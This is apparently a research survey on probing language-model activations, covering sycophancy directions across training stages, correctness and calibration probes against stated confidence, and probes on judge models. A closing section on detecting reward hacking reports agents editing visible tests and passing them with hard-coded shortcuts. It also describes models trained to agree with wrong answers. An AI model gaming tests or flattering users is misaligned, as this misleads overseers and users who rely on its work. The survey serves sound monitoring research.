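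One probe can detect both types even though their directions are separate. A probe trained on a mixture of the two reached 0.92 on each in Llama, as good as the specialised probes. But the training data have to include both types, so researchers have to know in advance which types to look for.

A single steering vector can also shift several kinds of sycophancy without distinguishing between them. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) attributes this to a dominant axis that all the kinds share, with the differences between them in less prominent dimensions. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found no usable direction for giving up an answer under pushback in the two models it tested.

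### Seven cues that can flip an answer

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, studied a wider range of influences in five model families: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B. They added one of seven misleading cues to multiple-choice questions:

- a user's suggestion of a wrong answer
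- a plausible but irrelevant argument for a wrong option
- a true but irrelevant fact that points towards one
- worked examples with wrong answers
- worked examples in which questions ending in "squares" go with a particular letter
- worked examples that follow a pattern of hindsight bias
- a fake earlier turn in which the model has already chosen the wrong option

Only the suggestion is sycophancy in the ordinary sense. The models had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning. Gupta and colleagues compared pairs of prompts, one with the cue and one without. They counted a pair as flipped if the model was right without the cue and chose the cue's letter with it, and as resisted if the model was right both times. They dropped pairs in which the model was wrong without the cue or the cue pointed to the right answer.

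For each cue and dataset, the direction is the difference between the mean hidden states of flipped and resisted prompts at the last token before the answer. Each test averaged one cue's directions over all but one dataset and applied the average to the dataset left out. The hindsight cue had only one dataset, so the test covers the other six cues. Mean AUROC ranged from 0.69 in Mistral to 0.82 in Qwen. For the suggested-answer cue alone, it ranged from 0.76 to 0.88. Balancing the answer letters made no significant difference, so the directions do not mainly encode a preference for a particular letter, such as B.

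This probe reads the activations only one token before the model answers. When Gupta and colleagues ran a pilot in which models reasoned before answering, the direction was much weaker and largely unrelated to the original one.

A causal test subtracted the direction from the activations at every layer, at a strength that left at least 90% of resisted answers correct. This restored the right answer in 7.4% of flipped cases in Llama and up to 20.1% in Qwen. Subtracting a random direction restored it in under 5%. The direction influences the choice, but at this strength at least about four in five flipped answers stayed wrong.

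The seven cues did not share one direction. In Qwen, the directions for four of them were similar, with cosine similarities of 0.72 to 0.85, but in Llama the same four were nearly unrelated on average. That fits the separation between factual and opinion sycophancy in Llama. Unrelated directions can still have overlapping effects. In a stronger steering test on Llama, using a cue's own direction recovered 29.2% of flipped answers, and using other cues' directions recovered 21.9%.

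### Borrowed labels and base models

Gupta and colleagues conclude that alignment tuning, their term for post-training, largely shapes this susceptibility. Part of their evidence is that most base models rarely flipped. The last two columns, calculated from their counts, give flipped pairs as a share of flipped and resisted pairs combined.

| Family | Flipped, base | Flipped, post-trained | Base count as share of post-trained | Flip rate, base | Flip rate, post-trained |
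|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 5,953 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 47% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62 | 5,222 | 1.2% | 1.6% | 32% |
| Mistral-7B | 95 | 5,626 | 1.7% | 6.6% | 50% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 280 | 7,146 | 3.9% | 7.6% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5,580 | 3,677 | 152% | 54% | 24% |

The ratio of counts exaggerates the difference between base and post-trained models, because the base models had far fewer usable pairs and so fewer chances to flip. Mistral's base model has about a sixtieth as many flips as its post-trained model, but its flip rate is about an eighth as high. Post-trained models still flip much more often in four families, while in Qwen the base model flips more often. Gupta and colleagues point out that Qwen's developers used earlier post-trained models to filter and generate some of the pretraining data, which might explain this, but they could not test it.

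A base model that never acts on a cue might still represent its influence. However, the base model produces almost no flipped pairs, so researchers cannot compute a direction from its own behaviour. Gupta and colleagues therefore used labels from the post-trained model. They ran the prompts on which that model had flipped or resisted through the base model, and tested whether the base model's activations separated the two groups.

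Such a probe might succeed only because the flipped questions are harder. The control was to repeat the test on the same questions without the cue, where any success has to come from the questions themselves. If the AUROC is 0.60 with the cue and 0.55 without it, the part specific to the cue is 0.05. This gap was slightly negative in Qwen and between 0.01 and 0.09 in the other four families. The base directions also had little in common with the post-trained ones, with average cosine similarities of 0.04 to 0.10 in those four families.

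Gupta and colleagues compare these gaps with the post-trained models' lead over random directions, 0.20 to 0.31, and conclude that post-training amplifies the signal three- to fivefold. But the base figure subtracts what the question alone reveals, while the post-trained figure subtracts only chance. A post-trained model is more likely to change an answer when its confidence is low, and its activations could well reveal that low confidence before any cue appears. Running the no-cue control on the post-trained models too would show how much of the difference remains.

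A weak probe result is also harder to interpret when the labels come from another model. If a base model gives in to the user on questions 1 to 50 and its post-trained version gives in on questions 51 to 100, the two are equally susceptible, but a probe on the base model would not detect the post-trained model's pattern.

In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) followed 741 checkpoints from 30 training histories. They planted a moral verdict in the conversation and measured how much more often the model dropped it when the user disagreed than when the user made a neutral remark. From base to final model, this excess changed by a median of 11 percentage points, rising in some lineages and falling in others. The pattern of which questions a model gave way on formed mostly during post-training. For six final models, they scored how well earlier checkpoints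 predicted this pattern, on a scale where 0 means no information beyond behaviour without pressure and 1 is the final model itself. The base checkpoint scored at most 0.15, while each model's own checkpoint after preference training scored 0.85 to 0.98. Adding the base model's hidden states improved the prediction by 0.07 to 0.18, so they contained a little information about the later pattern.

### The instruction-following objection

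Post-training teaches models to act on what users write, so the change might reflect a general sensitivity to instructions rather than a specific representation of bias. Gupta and colleagues reply that only the suggested answer resembles an instruction. Post-trained models also follow the other cues, which are distracting content, misleading examples or a fake earlier turn. In the four non-Qwen base models, the cue-specific gap was 0.17 for the suggested answer and averaged 0.03 for the five other cues tested.

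The reply shows that the change goes beyond obeying explicit suggestions. It also weakens the claim about sycophancy, because the cue closest to ordinary sycophancy is the one that already leaves a clear trace in base models. The other cues involve using worked examples and staying consistent with earlier turns, which an assistant also learns to do. Gupta and colleagues accept that post-training may broadly change how models use context. They found that a direction pooled from the other cues always worked less well than each cue's own direction. This counts against a single general "follow the context" direction, but not against several related changes.

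In their OLMo-2 results, the flip rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning. By then the directions predicted flips about as well as they did in the final model, with an AUROC of 0.755 against 0.759. Most of the change in this one lineage therefore came before preference training.

### Deference and capitulation

A flip rate mixes how far a suggestion moves a model with how firmly the model held its answer. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separated the two across 13 checkpoints, including four of Gupta and colleagues' families. They measured the model's lead, the log-odds of its own answer over the suggested one, with and without the suggestion:

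push = lead without the suggestion − lead with it

Post-training made the typical lead between two and twenty times as large, so a model could become more responsive to a suggestion and still flip less often. For example, a base model with a lead of 1 flips if a suggestion reduces the lead by 1.5, but a post-trained model with a lead of 6 keeps its answer even if the same suggestion reduces the lead by 3.

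Every base model already shifted towards suggested answers, and shifted more when the suggestion came from a professor than from a stranger described as usually wrong. In 196 of 200 such comparisons, the difference had the same direction in the base and released models. Some of the shift is priming, since merely mentioning an option had at least half the effect of the professor's endorsement.

The two studies differ on how readily base models switch to a suggested answer. In Gupta and colleagues' study, a Llama base model adopted only 2 of 412 suggested answers, whereas Yao and colleagues found that base models flipped more often than their post-trained versions. The studies used different prompts and different rules for reading an answer from the model's probabilities. Neither tested which difference matters, so the low number of flips in the table above may depend partly on the set-up.

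Yao and colleagues got a different result when the user objected after the model had answered. When the user only expressed doubt, the three base models they could measure mostly kept their correct answers. Every post-trained model changed its correct answers more often than its base did, and most released models abandoned over half of their low-confidence correct answers. But when the user named an alternative, even the Llama base model switched to it about half the time.

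That distinction also helps explain another apparent conflict. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) challenged models' correct answers with increasingly forceful rebuttals, the strongest of which offered justifications and citations. The same Llama base model abandoned its correct answer 59% of the time. In all three model lineages they studied, this rate was lower after supervised fine-tuning than in the base model. But two other measures rose with training. When given two options, the base models agreed with the user's stated opinion about 72% of the time, compared with 92–94% for the final models. A score for social sycophancy, which covers validating users and avoiding direct criticism, rose from 41–53% to 74–87%, almost entirely during supervised fine-tuning.

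Preference training raised the score in only four of Yang and colleagues' nine comparisons, but it can still add sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers can pass sycophancy from the models that wrote the answers to the model being trained, even when the topics seem neutral. The paper recommends taking both answers in a pair from models that are similarly sycophantic.

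### The same components, with a stronger effect

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, compared base and post-trained Llama-3.1-8B without borrowing labels. To find which attention heads contribute to the error, they ran a question with and without a stated wrong answer, copied the output of one head at a time from the run without the wrong answer into the run with it, and measured how far this restored the right answer.

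A few attention heads in the first half of the network carry the stated opinion, before later heads retrieve an answer. Seven of the ten most influential early heads were the same in the base and post-trained models, but the ten strongest in the post-trained model had more than twice the effect they had in the base model. The heads that retrieve answers hardly changed. For this model and this kind of error, post-training amplified a mechanism that already existed. The prompts in this comparison stated "The answer is (B)" without attributing it to anyone, because base models have no settled convention for who "I" is. The experiment therefore tests only whether a model follows an assertion, which is one part of deferring to a user.

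Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, found one kind of sycophancy direction even earlier in training. They had OLMo-3-7B checkpoints write about sycophantic characters and took the difference in hidden states between this and contrasting text. A usable direction appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and directions from base checkpoints still steered the post-trained model. This is evidence that post-training does not have to create such a direction from nothing. It does not show that the base model was sycophantic, because being able to portray a flatterer is different from flattering users.

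Gupta and colleagues write that post-training largely shapes susceptibility to sycophancy, which is better supported than the stronger claim that post-training creates it. The evidence for the stronger claim is best for models giving way when a user merely expresses doubt, which was rare in the base models that Yao and colleagues tested. It is weak for models following an answer the user states. The training stage at which yielding increases also varies by model. Huang and Cai saw it jump in OLMo-3 7B when instruction data entered late pretraining, but in Apertus 8B only at supervised fine-tuning.

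### What a clean reading leaves unchecked

If a probe for factual retractions flags nothing, other kinds of sycophancy may still be present. In Llama-3.1-8B, the factual probe was not much better than guessing on opinions. Praise is even less related to factual retraction, since its direction is nearly perpendicular to those for agreement. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew was notorious for praise and validation, which a probe for factual retractions might well have missed. None of the directions above was designed for the broader social sycophancy that Yang and colleagues measured.

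The form of pressure affects which attention heads are involved, even when the subject is always a fact. Chen and colleagues found that eight of the ten main early heads stayed the same when the user named a wrong answer in a second turn, but only four did when the user just asked whether the model was sure. Some of the heads specific to this bare doubt seem to suppress the original answer. A probe trained on one form of pressure therefore needs to be tested on the other. Genadi and colleagues' probe, for example, was trained on bare doubt and would need a test on suggested answers.

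The choice of test questions can also hide a problem. In one of Huang and Cai's moral scenarios, someone puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. When a user disagreed with Hermes-3's verdict, the chance that the model would drop it rose from 12% to 94%. For Meta's own post-trained model, built on the same Llama base, the chance rose only from 49% to 60%.

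## Reading uncertainty from hidden states and comparing it with stated confidence

A model is less likely to abandon a firmly held answer when a user objects, but that answer may still be wrong. A correctness probe estimates the chance that an answer is right. Researchers fit the probe to the model's own answers, each labelled right or wrong. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) also fits a probe to the model's accuracy on each question, measured over 50 attempts.

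A model's stated confidence may reflect its readiness to commit to an answer more than it reflects the evidence for that answer. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Kumaran in which stated confidence predicted whether a model would submit an answer or abstain far better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

A token's probability depends on everything the model has already written, so it can be high after a mistake, as *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) explains. If a model wrongly works out that a journey takes three hours, it may give the answer "3 hours" a probability near 1 because that answer follows from its working.

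In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell used hidden states to separate true statements from false ones, and Collin Burns and colleagues looked for a signal of truth in them without labelled examples. Two papers from 2025 disagreed about how strong this signal is. Gekhman and colleagues argued that models encode more factual knowledge than they express in their outputs, while Servedio and colleagues found that hidden states were a poor guide to which of a model's own attempts was right. Most of this work used models that do not reason before answering, and tested how well probes rank answers rather than whether their probabilities are accurate.

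### A probe at the last token before the answer

Xi and colleagues tested calibration in two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. Each model reasoned about a factual question, then wrote an answer and a confidence score from 1 to 100. The probe was a logistic regression on the hidden state at the last token before the answer, so it could draw on all the reasoning. They trained it on responses to 10,000 TriviaQA questions and used only TriviaQA to choose the layer. They tested it on 1,000 new TriviaQA questions and 1,000 from each of three other benchmarks, with ten responses per question.

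These are the results for Qwen3-14B. The stated-confidence AUROC for SimpleQA follows from the reported average over the last three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 | 0.825 | 0.948 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 | 0.812 | 0.913 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 | 0.705 | 0.826 |
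| SimpleQA | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 | about 0.63 | 0.704 |

The probe did better than stated confidence on both measures in every case. Ministral showed the same pattern. On TriviaQA, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.247 for stated confidence and 0.023 for the probe. On NQ-open, the ECE was 0.513 for stated confidence and 0.106 for the probe.

A small invented example shows how two sources of confidence can differ this much on the same answers. Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets four right:

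| Source | Confidence | Answers | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 90% | 8 | 4 | 0.40 |
| Stated | 70% | 2 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Probe | 80% | 5 | 4 | 0.00 |
| Probe | 10% | 5 | 0 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.46 for stated confidence and 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 for the probe. The probe also ranks the answers better, with an AUROC of 0.92 compared with 0.67 for stated confidence, because only one wrong answer gets the same top score as the right ones.

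Some of the real probe's success could come from visible signs of doubt, such as the hedges that often appear in the reasoning. To test this, Xi and colleagues fitted a classifier to the length of the response, the number of hesitations, the stated score and the token probabilities. On TriviaQA the classifier came fairly close to the probe, with an ECE of 0.042 and an AUROC of 0.858. On the other three benchmarks its ECE averaged 0.332, against 0.056 for the probe. None of these features captures what the question is about, so the comparison doesn't show how much a classifier could predict from the question's words alone.

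The exact figures on new benchmarks also involve some luck. Forty versions of the Qwen probe performed almost equally well on TriviaQA validation data, but on EntityQuestions the worst of them had an ECE of 0.079, compared with 0.014 for the selected version. Even the worst version's ECE was far below the 0.529 for stated confidence. Grading errors probably don't explain this gap, since a human check of 500 automatically graded responses left the ECE unchanged for both the probe and stated confidence.

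The advantage extends beyond trivia to forecasting. For an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.044 for a probe and 0.093 for the model's stated probability. Signals from attention heads can also work. In *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026), a probe on attention heads and a logistic regression on hidden states had nearly the same average AUROC (0.867 and 0.868) when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. Which components carry the signal is still unsettled. According to *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models* (2026), a probe trained on questions alone may not work when the prompt also includes a passage to consult, because the passage changes what the internal signals mean.

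### Good calibration with weak ranking

A forecast can have a low ECE without separating right answers from wrong ones. Qwen answered only 6.6% of SimpleQA questions correctly, so predicting 6.6% for every answer would have given an ECE of zero but wouldn't have ranked the answers at all. The probe did rank them to some extent, but its ECE of 0.075 was larger than Qwen's accuracy of 0.066.

The constant forecast would have a Brier score of about 0.06, compared with 0.076 for the probe and 0.532 for stated confidence. The probe therefore did far better than stated confidence but slightly worse than a fixed guess at the average, though a developer would need labelled answers to know that average. The probe's low ECE mostly reflects that it gave low scores to a set of answers that were nearly all wrong.

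A high AUROC can also mislead if the probe only detects which questions are easier. If a model gets one question right in all ten attempts and another wrong in all ten, such a probe will have a perfect AUROC even if it can't distinguish right and wrong answers to the same question. When Xi and colleagues compared only answers to the same question, the probe's AUROC was 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for Ministral, no better than counting how often the model gave each answer.

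As a result, the probe was little help in choosing between attempts. With 32 attempts per TriviaQA question, picking the one with the highest probe score gave Qwen 77.8% accuracy, and taking the most common answer gave 77.1%. At least one attempt was right on 87.9% of the questions. On NQ-open, choosing by probe score did worse than taking the most common answer, at 45.8% against 49.2%.

Consistent mistakes are harder for the probe to detect. Xi and colleagues repeated the experiment on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and shuffled the options. When Qwen chose the same wrong answer in every order, the probe still gave that answer an average score of 67%. The probe seems much better at detecting a lack of knowledge than a false belief, so a high score would be falsely reassuring when the model is confidently wrong.

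### What recalibration can recover

Comparing a probe with raw stated confidence favours the probe, because researchers fit the probe to labelled answers but usually use stated confidence without adjustment. They can recalibrate stated confidence on the same labels by fitting a function that maps each score to a new one. This function is a logistic curve in Platt scaling and a rising step function in isotonic regression.

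After isotonic regression on TriviaQA, Qwen's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.013, as good as the probe's 0.015. Its AUROC stayed at 0.825, well below the probe's 0.948, because recalibrating with an increasing function does not change the order of the scores. The correction also transferred poorly to the other three benchmarks, where the recalibrated ECE averaged 0.274, about half the original but five times the probe's. A few thousand labels can fix the scale of stated confidence on a familiar task, so most of the probe's advantage lies in ranking answers and transferring to other tasks.

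On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the TriviaQA probe still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities were no longer accurate.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, studied confidence on tasks that resemble AI oversight, such as judging whether an assistant's message is deceptive. A linear probe on Qwen3.5-9B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.141, which Platt scaling reduced to 0.072. For a small neural network, the ECE fell from 0.125 to 0.039. For three other models, they recalibrated confidence signals taken only from the model's output, including stated confidence and agreement between repeated answers, and got ECEs between 0.04 and 0.09, similar to those of the recalibrated probes. They decline to rank the methods, which they tested on different models and questions.

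They also warn that pooling several datasets can make calibration look better than it is. The output signals with an ECE of 0.04 to 0.09 over all the data had an ECE of 0.14 to 0.18 within individual datasets. For example, if a model is always 70% confident but is right 85% of the time on one task and 55% on another task of the same size, the errors cancel and the pooled ECE is zero, even though the confidence is off by 15 points on each task.

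### Training a model to state the probe's estimate

Users of a text-only service cannot read hidden states, so Xi and colleagues trained models to write the probe's estimate as their stated confidence. They sampled 20 responses to each TriviaQA training question and replaced the model's stated confidence with the probe's score, both at the end of each response and wherever the reasoning mentioned it. A second model removed responses whose tone no longer matched the number. They then fine-tuned the base model on 10,000 of the edited responses.

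In one example, Qwen answered York, with a stated confidence of 85, when asked for the first British city to be a European City of Culture. The correct answer was Glasgow. The probe's score was 0.665, so the training example kept York and changed the confidence to 66. The method adjusts only the confidence, and here the new number was still much too high.

The table compares several ways to improve Qwen's stated confidence. ConfTuner, an existing method, trains only the final confidence score, based on whether the answer was right.

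| Method | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, other three | AUROC, other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Isotonic regression on TriviaQA | 0.013 | 0.274 | 0.714 |
| Fine-tuning, confidence left as it was | 0.159 | 0.522 | 0.723 |
| Fine-tuning on measured accuracy | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| ConfTuner | 0.048 | 0.125 | 0.815 |
| Fine-tuning on probe scores | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
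| Fine-tuning on the question's average probe score | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 |

The improvement came mainly from the new confidence labels, since fine-tuning on the same kind of responses without them barely helped. ConfTuner ranked answers better than the models trained on probe scores and had a slightly better Brier score on the other benchmarks. But it did not train the confidence that models sometimes mention while reasoning. When a response contained both this confidence and a final one, the two differed by more than 20 points 28% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the model trained on probe scores.

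Training on measured accuracy, which is how often the model got each question right, produced a worse model than training on the probe's labels, even though measured accuracy was the closer estimate of the model's accuracy on the training questions. To find out why, Xi and colleagues combined the ranking from one set of labels with the values from the other. The probe's ranking with the measured-accuracy values gave an ECE of 0.145 on the other benchmarks, while the measured-accuracy ranking with the probe's values gave 0.233. Most of the benefit therefore came from the probe's ranking.

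Their explanation is that the probe's ranking depends on information in the hidden state, which the model can learn to report. Measured accuracy also varies for reasons the hidden state does not reflect, and the model can only memorise that variation question by question. This fits the finding that the model matched the probe-ranked labels more closely in training, but it is still an inference. The method differs from using a correctness probe as a reward in reinforcement learning because the probe's scores stay fixed throughout fine-tuning.

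The improvement in calibration carried over to multiple-choice questions, where Qwen's ECE on MMLU fell from 0.085 to 0.023. However, the trained model stayed confident about mistakes it made consistently, a weakness it inherited from the probe.

### Calibration after training for sycophancy

If rewards for agreement make a model sycophantic, they might also make it overconfident. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) compared three versions of Qwen3-8B. The first had no further training. The second, a neutral control, was trained on 3,000 TriviaQA questions with correct answers. The third was trained with GRPO for 750 steps, with a reward of +1 for agreeing with a wrong answer planted in the prompt, −1 for contradicting it and +0.2 for hedging. Language that expressed certainty received up to 0.5 more.

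Sahoo then tested all three on 1,000 MMLU questions, measuring confidence as the probability of the most likely option among A, B, C and D in the model's output just before it answered. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap between average confidence and accuracy in any group of answers with similar confidence.

| Version | Accuracy | ECE | Maximum calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
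| No further training | 55.6% | 0.097 | 0.199 |
| Neutral fine-tuning | 53.9% | 0.099 | 0.213 |
| Sycophancy training | 54.9% | 0.103 | 0.223 |

Calibration error (ECE) was slightly higher after sycophancy training, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.38 against the untrained version and p = 0.41 against the neutral one). The title refers to a collapse, which Sahoo describes as where the trend is heading rather than something the experiment observed.

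Sahoo also recalibrated each version with 200 labelled questions. The sycophantic version's ECE was then 0.042 and the neutral version's 0.037, and Sahoo interprets this gap as damage that recalibration could not repair. But the version with no further training had the highest ECE after recalibration, 0.060, so the gap is weak evidence of lasting harm.

This null result leaves open whether sycophancy training harms calibration. Before training, Qwen corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts, and the main results do not include how often it agreed afterwards, so the training may have had little effect on its behaviour. The test could also have missed a real change, because the reward encouraged confident wording and the test measured only the probabilities of four letters. It did not measure stated confidence or hidden states, so a correctness probe might have given a different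 result.

### Probes for models that judge other models

Developers often use one language model to judge another's answers, and these judgements can serve as training rewards. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict whether a judge's verdict was correct. The judge compared two responses, reasoned in writing, expressed its uncertainty and gave a verdict. The probes read the hidden state at the last token, so they could use any doubts the judge had written down.

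The probe's training data came from PPE and did not include JudgeBench or RewardBench. The J1 models are versions of the same judges with extra training for judging, and each has its own probe. In each pair of figures, the first is the ECE of stated confidence and the second is the ECE of the probe.

| Judge | PPE, correctness | JudgeBench | RewardBench | Probe AUROC, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
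| Llama 8B | 0.174 / 0.075 | 0.188 / 0.119 | 0.038 / 0.145 | 0.52 |
| J1 Llama 8B | 0.213 / 0.069 | 0.263 / 0.135 | 0.007 / 0.190 | 0.55 |
| Llama 70B | 0.131 / 0.025 | 0.145 / 0.077 | 0.045 / 0.067 | 0.58 |
| J1 Llama 70B | 0.074 / 0.018 | 0.155 / 0.074 | 0.078 / 0.140 | 0.63 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.108 / 0.028 | 0.107 / 0.059 | 0.027 / 0.106 | 0.71 |
| J1 Qwen 32B | 0.105 / 0.039 | 0.113 / 0.048 | 0.043 / 0.128 | 0.69 |

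The probes were better calibrated than stated confidence on PPE and JudgeBench but worse on RewardBench. Radharapu and colleagues attribute the reversal to RewardBench being easier. A judge that always states 90% confidence has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.30 when it is right 60% of the time and zero when it is right 90% of the time. An overconfident judge can therefore appear well calibrated on an easy benchmark, while a probe that became cautious through training on harder material gives scores that are too low. They argue that such caution is useful where errors have serious consequences. It is still miscalibration, and it means the probe's probabilities depend on how difficult its training data were.

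The last column is a bigger concern for anyone who wants to find the wrong verdicts. An AUROC of 0.52 is barely better than guessing, and the best judge's probe reached only 0.71. For these six judges, the probe's AUROC was at most 0.06 higher than that of stated confidence, and for two of them it was only 0.002 higher. For another judge, GPT-OSS-20B, stated confidence had a slightly higher AUROC than the probe.

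*Auditing the Judge* (2026), a more recent paper on judge models, calls for experiments that separately vary the dataset, the numerical precision of the model's weights and the maximum output length, to find out which of these changes invalidates such a probe.

### Locating the step where the reasoning fails

A monitor that finds the faulty step would be more useful than one that only flags the final answer as doubtful, because the model could resume from the last sound step. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested this on hard mathematics problems with two Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. They split each solution into steps and had the model continue from many of them, usually 8 or 16 times each, to see how often it still reached the right answer.

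The failures fell into three types. In a capability gap, the model almost never succeeded, even from the start. In a near miss, it could have succeeded from every point tested. In a single-step failure, it could have succeeded until one step, after which at most about one in ten continuations was correct.

Subhnil and colleagues' correctness probe was a small transformer that read the hidden states of all the steps so far. It reached an AUROC of 0.81 for both models, while a text-only baseline with eleven features, such as sentence length and how often the solution backtracks, reached 0.78 and 0.77. The probe's lead was real but smaller than the 0.05 they had set in advance as the minimum for claiming that it used information in the hidden states. Adding the probe's score to the text features still improved predictions by 0.03 to 0.04, so it carried some information that those features lacked.

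The probe was well calibrated overall, with an ECE of 0.014 for the smaller model and 0.024 for the larger. Yet in the larger model, 81% of single-step failures, 80% of capability gaps and 47% of near misses received a score of 50% or higher. A probe can have a low ECE and still miss many errors when most answers are right. If 80 of 100 solutions are correct and a probe gives all 100 a score of 80%, its ECE is zero, but it misses all 20 errors at a threshold of 50%. Raising the threshold would reduce the miss rate but cause more false alarms.

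The order of the failure types by probe score also depended on how the probe was trained. The correctness probe usually scored single-step failures higher than near misses. A second probe on the same hidden states, trained partly on the success rates of the continuations, did the opposite. The probes differed in other ways too, so the training labels may not be the only cause, but neither order can be attributed to the model alone.

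The main baseline for finding the faulty step was a rule that ignored the content and always picked the same relative position in the solution. This rule is hard to beat because the faulty step tends to come late, typically 70% to 75% of the way through. In the smaller model, a probe trained to find the step came within two steps of it 46.3% of the time, compared with 46.9% for the rule, and did not beat the rule in any of ten training runs. In the larger model, the only probe tested came within two steps 42.9% of the time, compared with 50.3% for the rule.

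None of the probes tested found the location reliably, but the hidden states might still contain it. Averaging five of the probes for the smaller model beat the rule by 2.6 points under one of two training settings, which suggests that those probes had picked up something beyond length. The target was also noisy, because a handful of continuations gives only a rough estimate of the success rate. In about half of the solutions, the activations recorded for the final step came from an earlier step.

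### Detecting a likely error without correcting it

Even when a probe predicts failure well, acting on its prediction may not help. In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) had models solve mathematics problems and used a probe to decide when to interrupt them. When the probe predicted a low chance of success, the model asked a question about its partial solution, received an answer, usually from the same model, and rewrote the current step.

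The probe's Brier score was 0.157 for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and 0.121 for one with 14 billion. But the interruptions made correct solutions wrong as often as they made wrong ones correct. Luo and colleagues conclude that a model does not necessarily use the correctness signal in its hidden state to assess its own work. Their experiment does not test this directly, because it added new text instead of manipulating the signal itself. Subhnil and colleagues cite a more direct test by Yuan and colleagues (2026), who steered two post-trained models along a correctness probe's direction and found no consistent gain in accuracy. The evidence that hidden states contain information about correctness is therefore much stronger than the evidence that models use it when they answer.

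### Before and after post-training

Post-training may preserve a base model's accurate internal estimate of its own correctness while distorting what the model writes. This would explain the results above, but none of the experiments tests it. A test would require correctness probes on a base model and its post-trained version, with the same questions and with labels from each model's own answers. Xi and colleagues fine-tuned base models, but the calibration results above come from probes on the reasoning models.

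Sahoo cites Kadavath et al. (2022) and Tian et al. (2023) as finding that post-trained models were less well calibrated than their base versions. Those findings concern the text models write and their token probabilities, so we can't tell from them how post-training affected the hidden states.

The J1 judges allow a partial comparison because each has a counterpart without the extra training. On PPE correctness, the extra training changed the probe's ECE by no more than 0.011. On JudgeBench, the probe's AUROC rose slightly for both Llama judges and fell slightly for Qwen. The signal therefore seems about as strong after the extra training as before. However, the counterparts could already follow instructions to act as judges, which suggests they had also been post-trained, and each judge had a new probe.

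*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) follows one model, OLMo-2-7B, from its base version through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. Its probes detect information given earlier in the prompt, not whether an answer is correct. During supervised fine-tuning, probe accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953, and the number of times the model failed to recall the information fell from 194 to 58 out of 400. Probe accuracy then levelled off. The joint improvement is evidence that post-training changes more than what a model writes.

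Reinforcement learning on code produced a different result in a related model, OLMo-3-7B. Over 2,400 training steps, the model's recall fell from 59% to 51% on prompts with ten items to remember, while a probe refitted as the model changed showed no clear trend. The explanation predicts this kind of gap between hidden state and output, but the lack of a clear trend does not prove that the information stayed constant. The result also does not show whether a frozen probe would have kept working.

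## Detecting reward hacking from the activations of fine-tuned models and agents

A correctness probe can take its labels from an answer key. Reward hacking is harder to label, because an honest solution and a hacked one can earn the same reward and differ only in how the model earned it. Researchers label it using tests hidden from the model, a judge's verdict on the response, or the model's training data. A probe learns to detect whatever its labels mark, so two "reward-hacking probes" may detect different things.

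### Tests, judges and training data as labels

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared hidden tests with judges for detecting reward hacking on 154 hard programming problems. Agents could read and edit the visible tests, but the researchers withheld 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. The hidden tests did not always separate honest solutions, which should pass both sets, from hacks, which should pass only the visible one. Some honest programs missed an unusual case and failed a hidden test, and in three cases Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, passed every test with shortcuts that did not solve the general problem. Some programs with hard-coded answers failed even the visible tests, so a label that counts only passing programs as hacks would miss them.

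Language-model judges did better. On problems with unambiguous tests, GPT-5 caught all 12 known hacks and wrongly flagged one solution. But 12 is a small sample, and human reviewers mostly checked solutions that an automated method had already flagged, so they could have overlooked hacks that every method missed. Judges can also agree and still be wrong. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs. A small audit aimed at disagreements included 23 cases where they agreed, and a human reviewer contradicted them in five of these.

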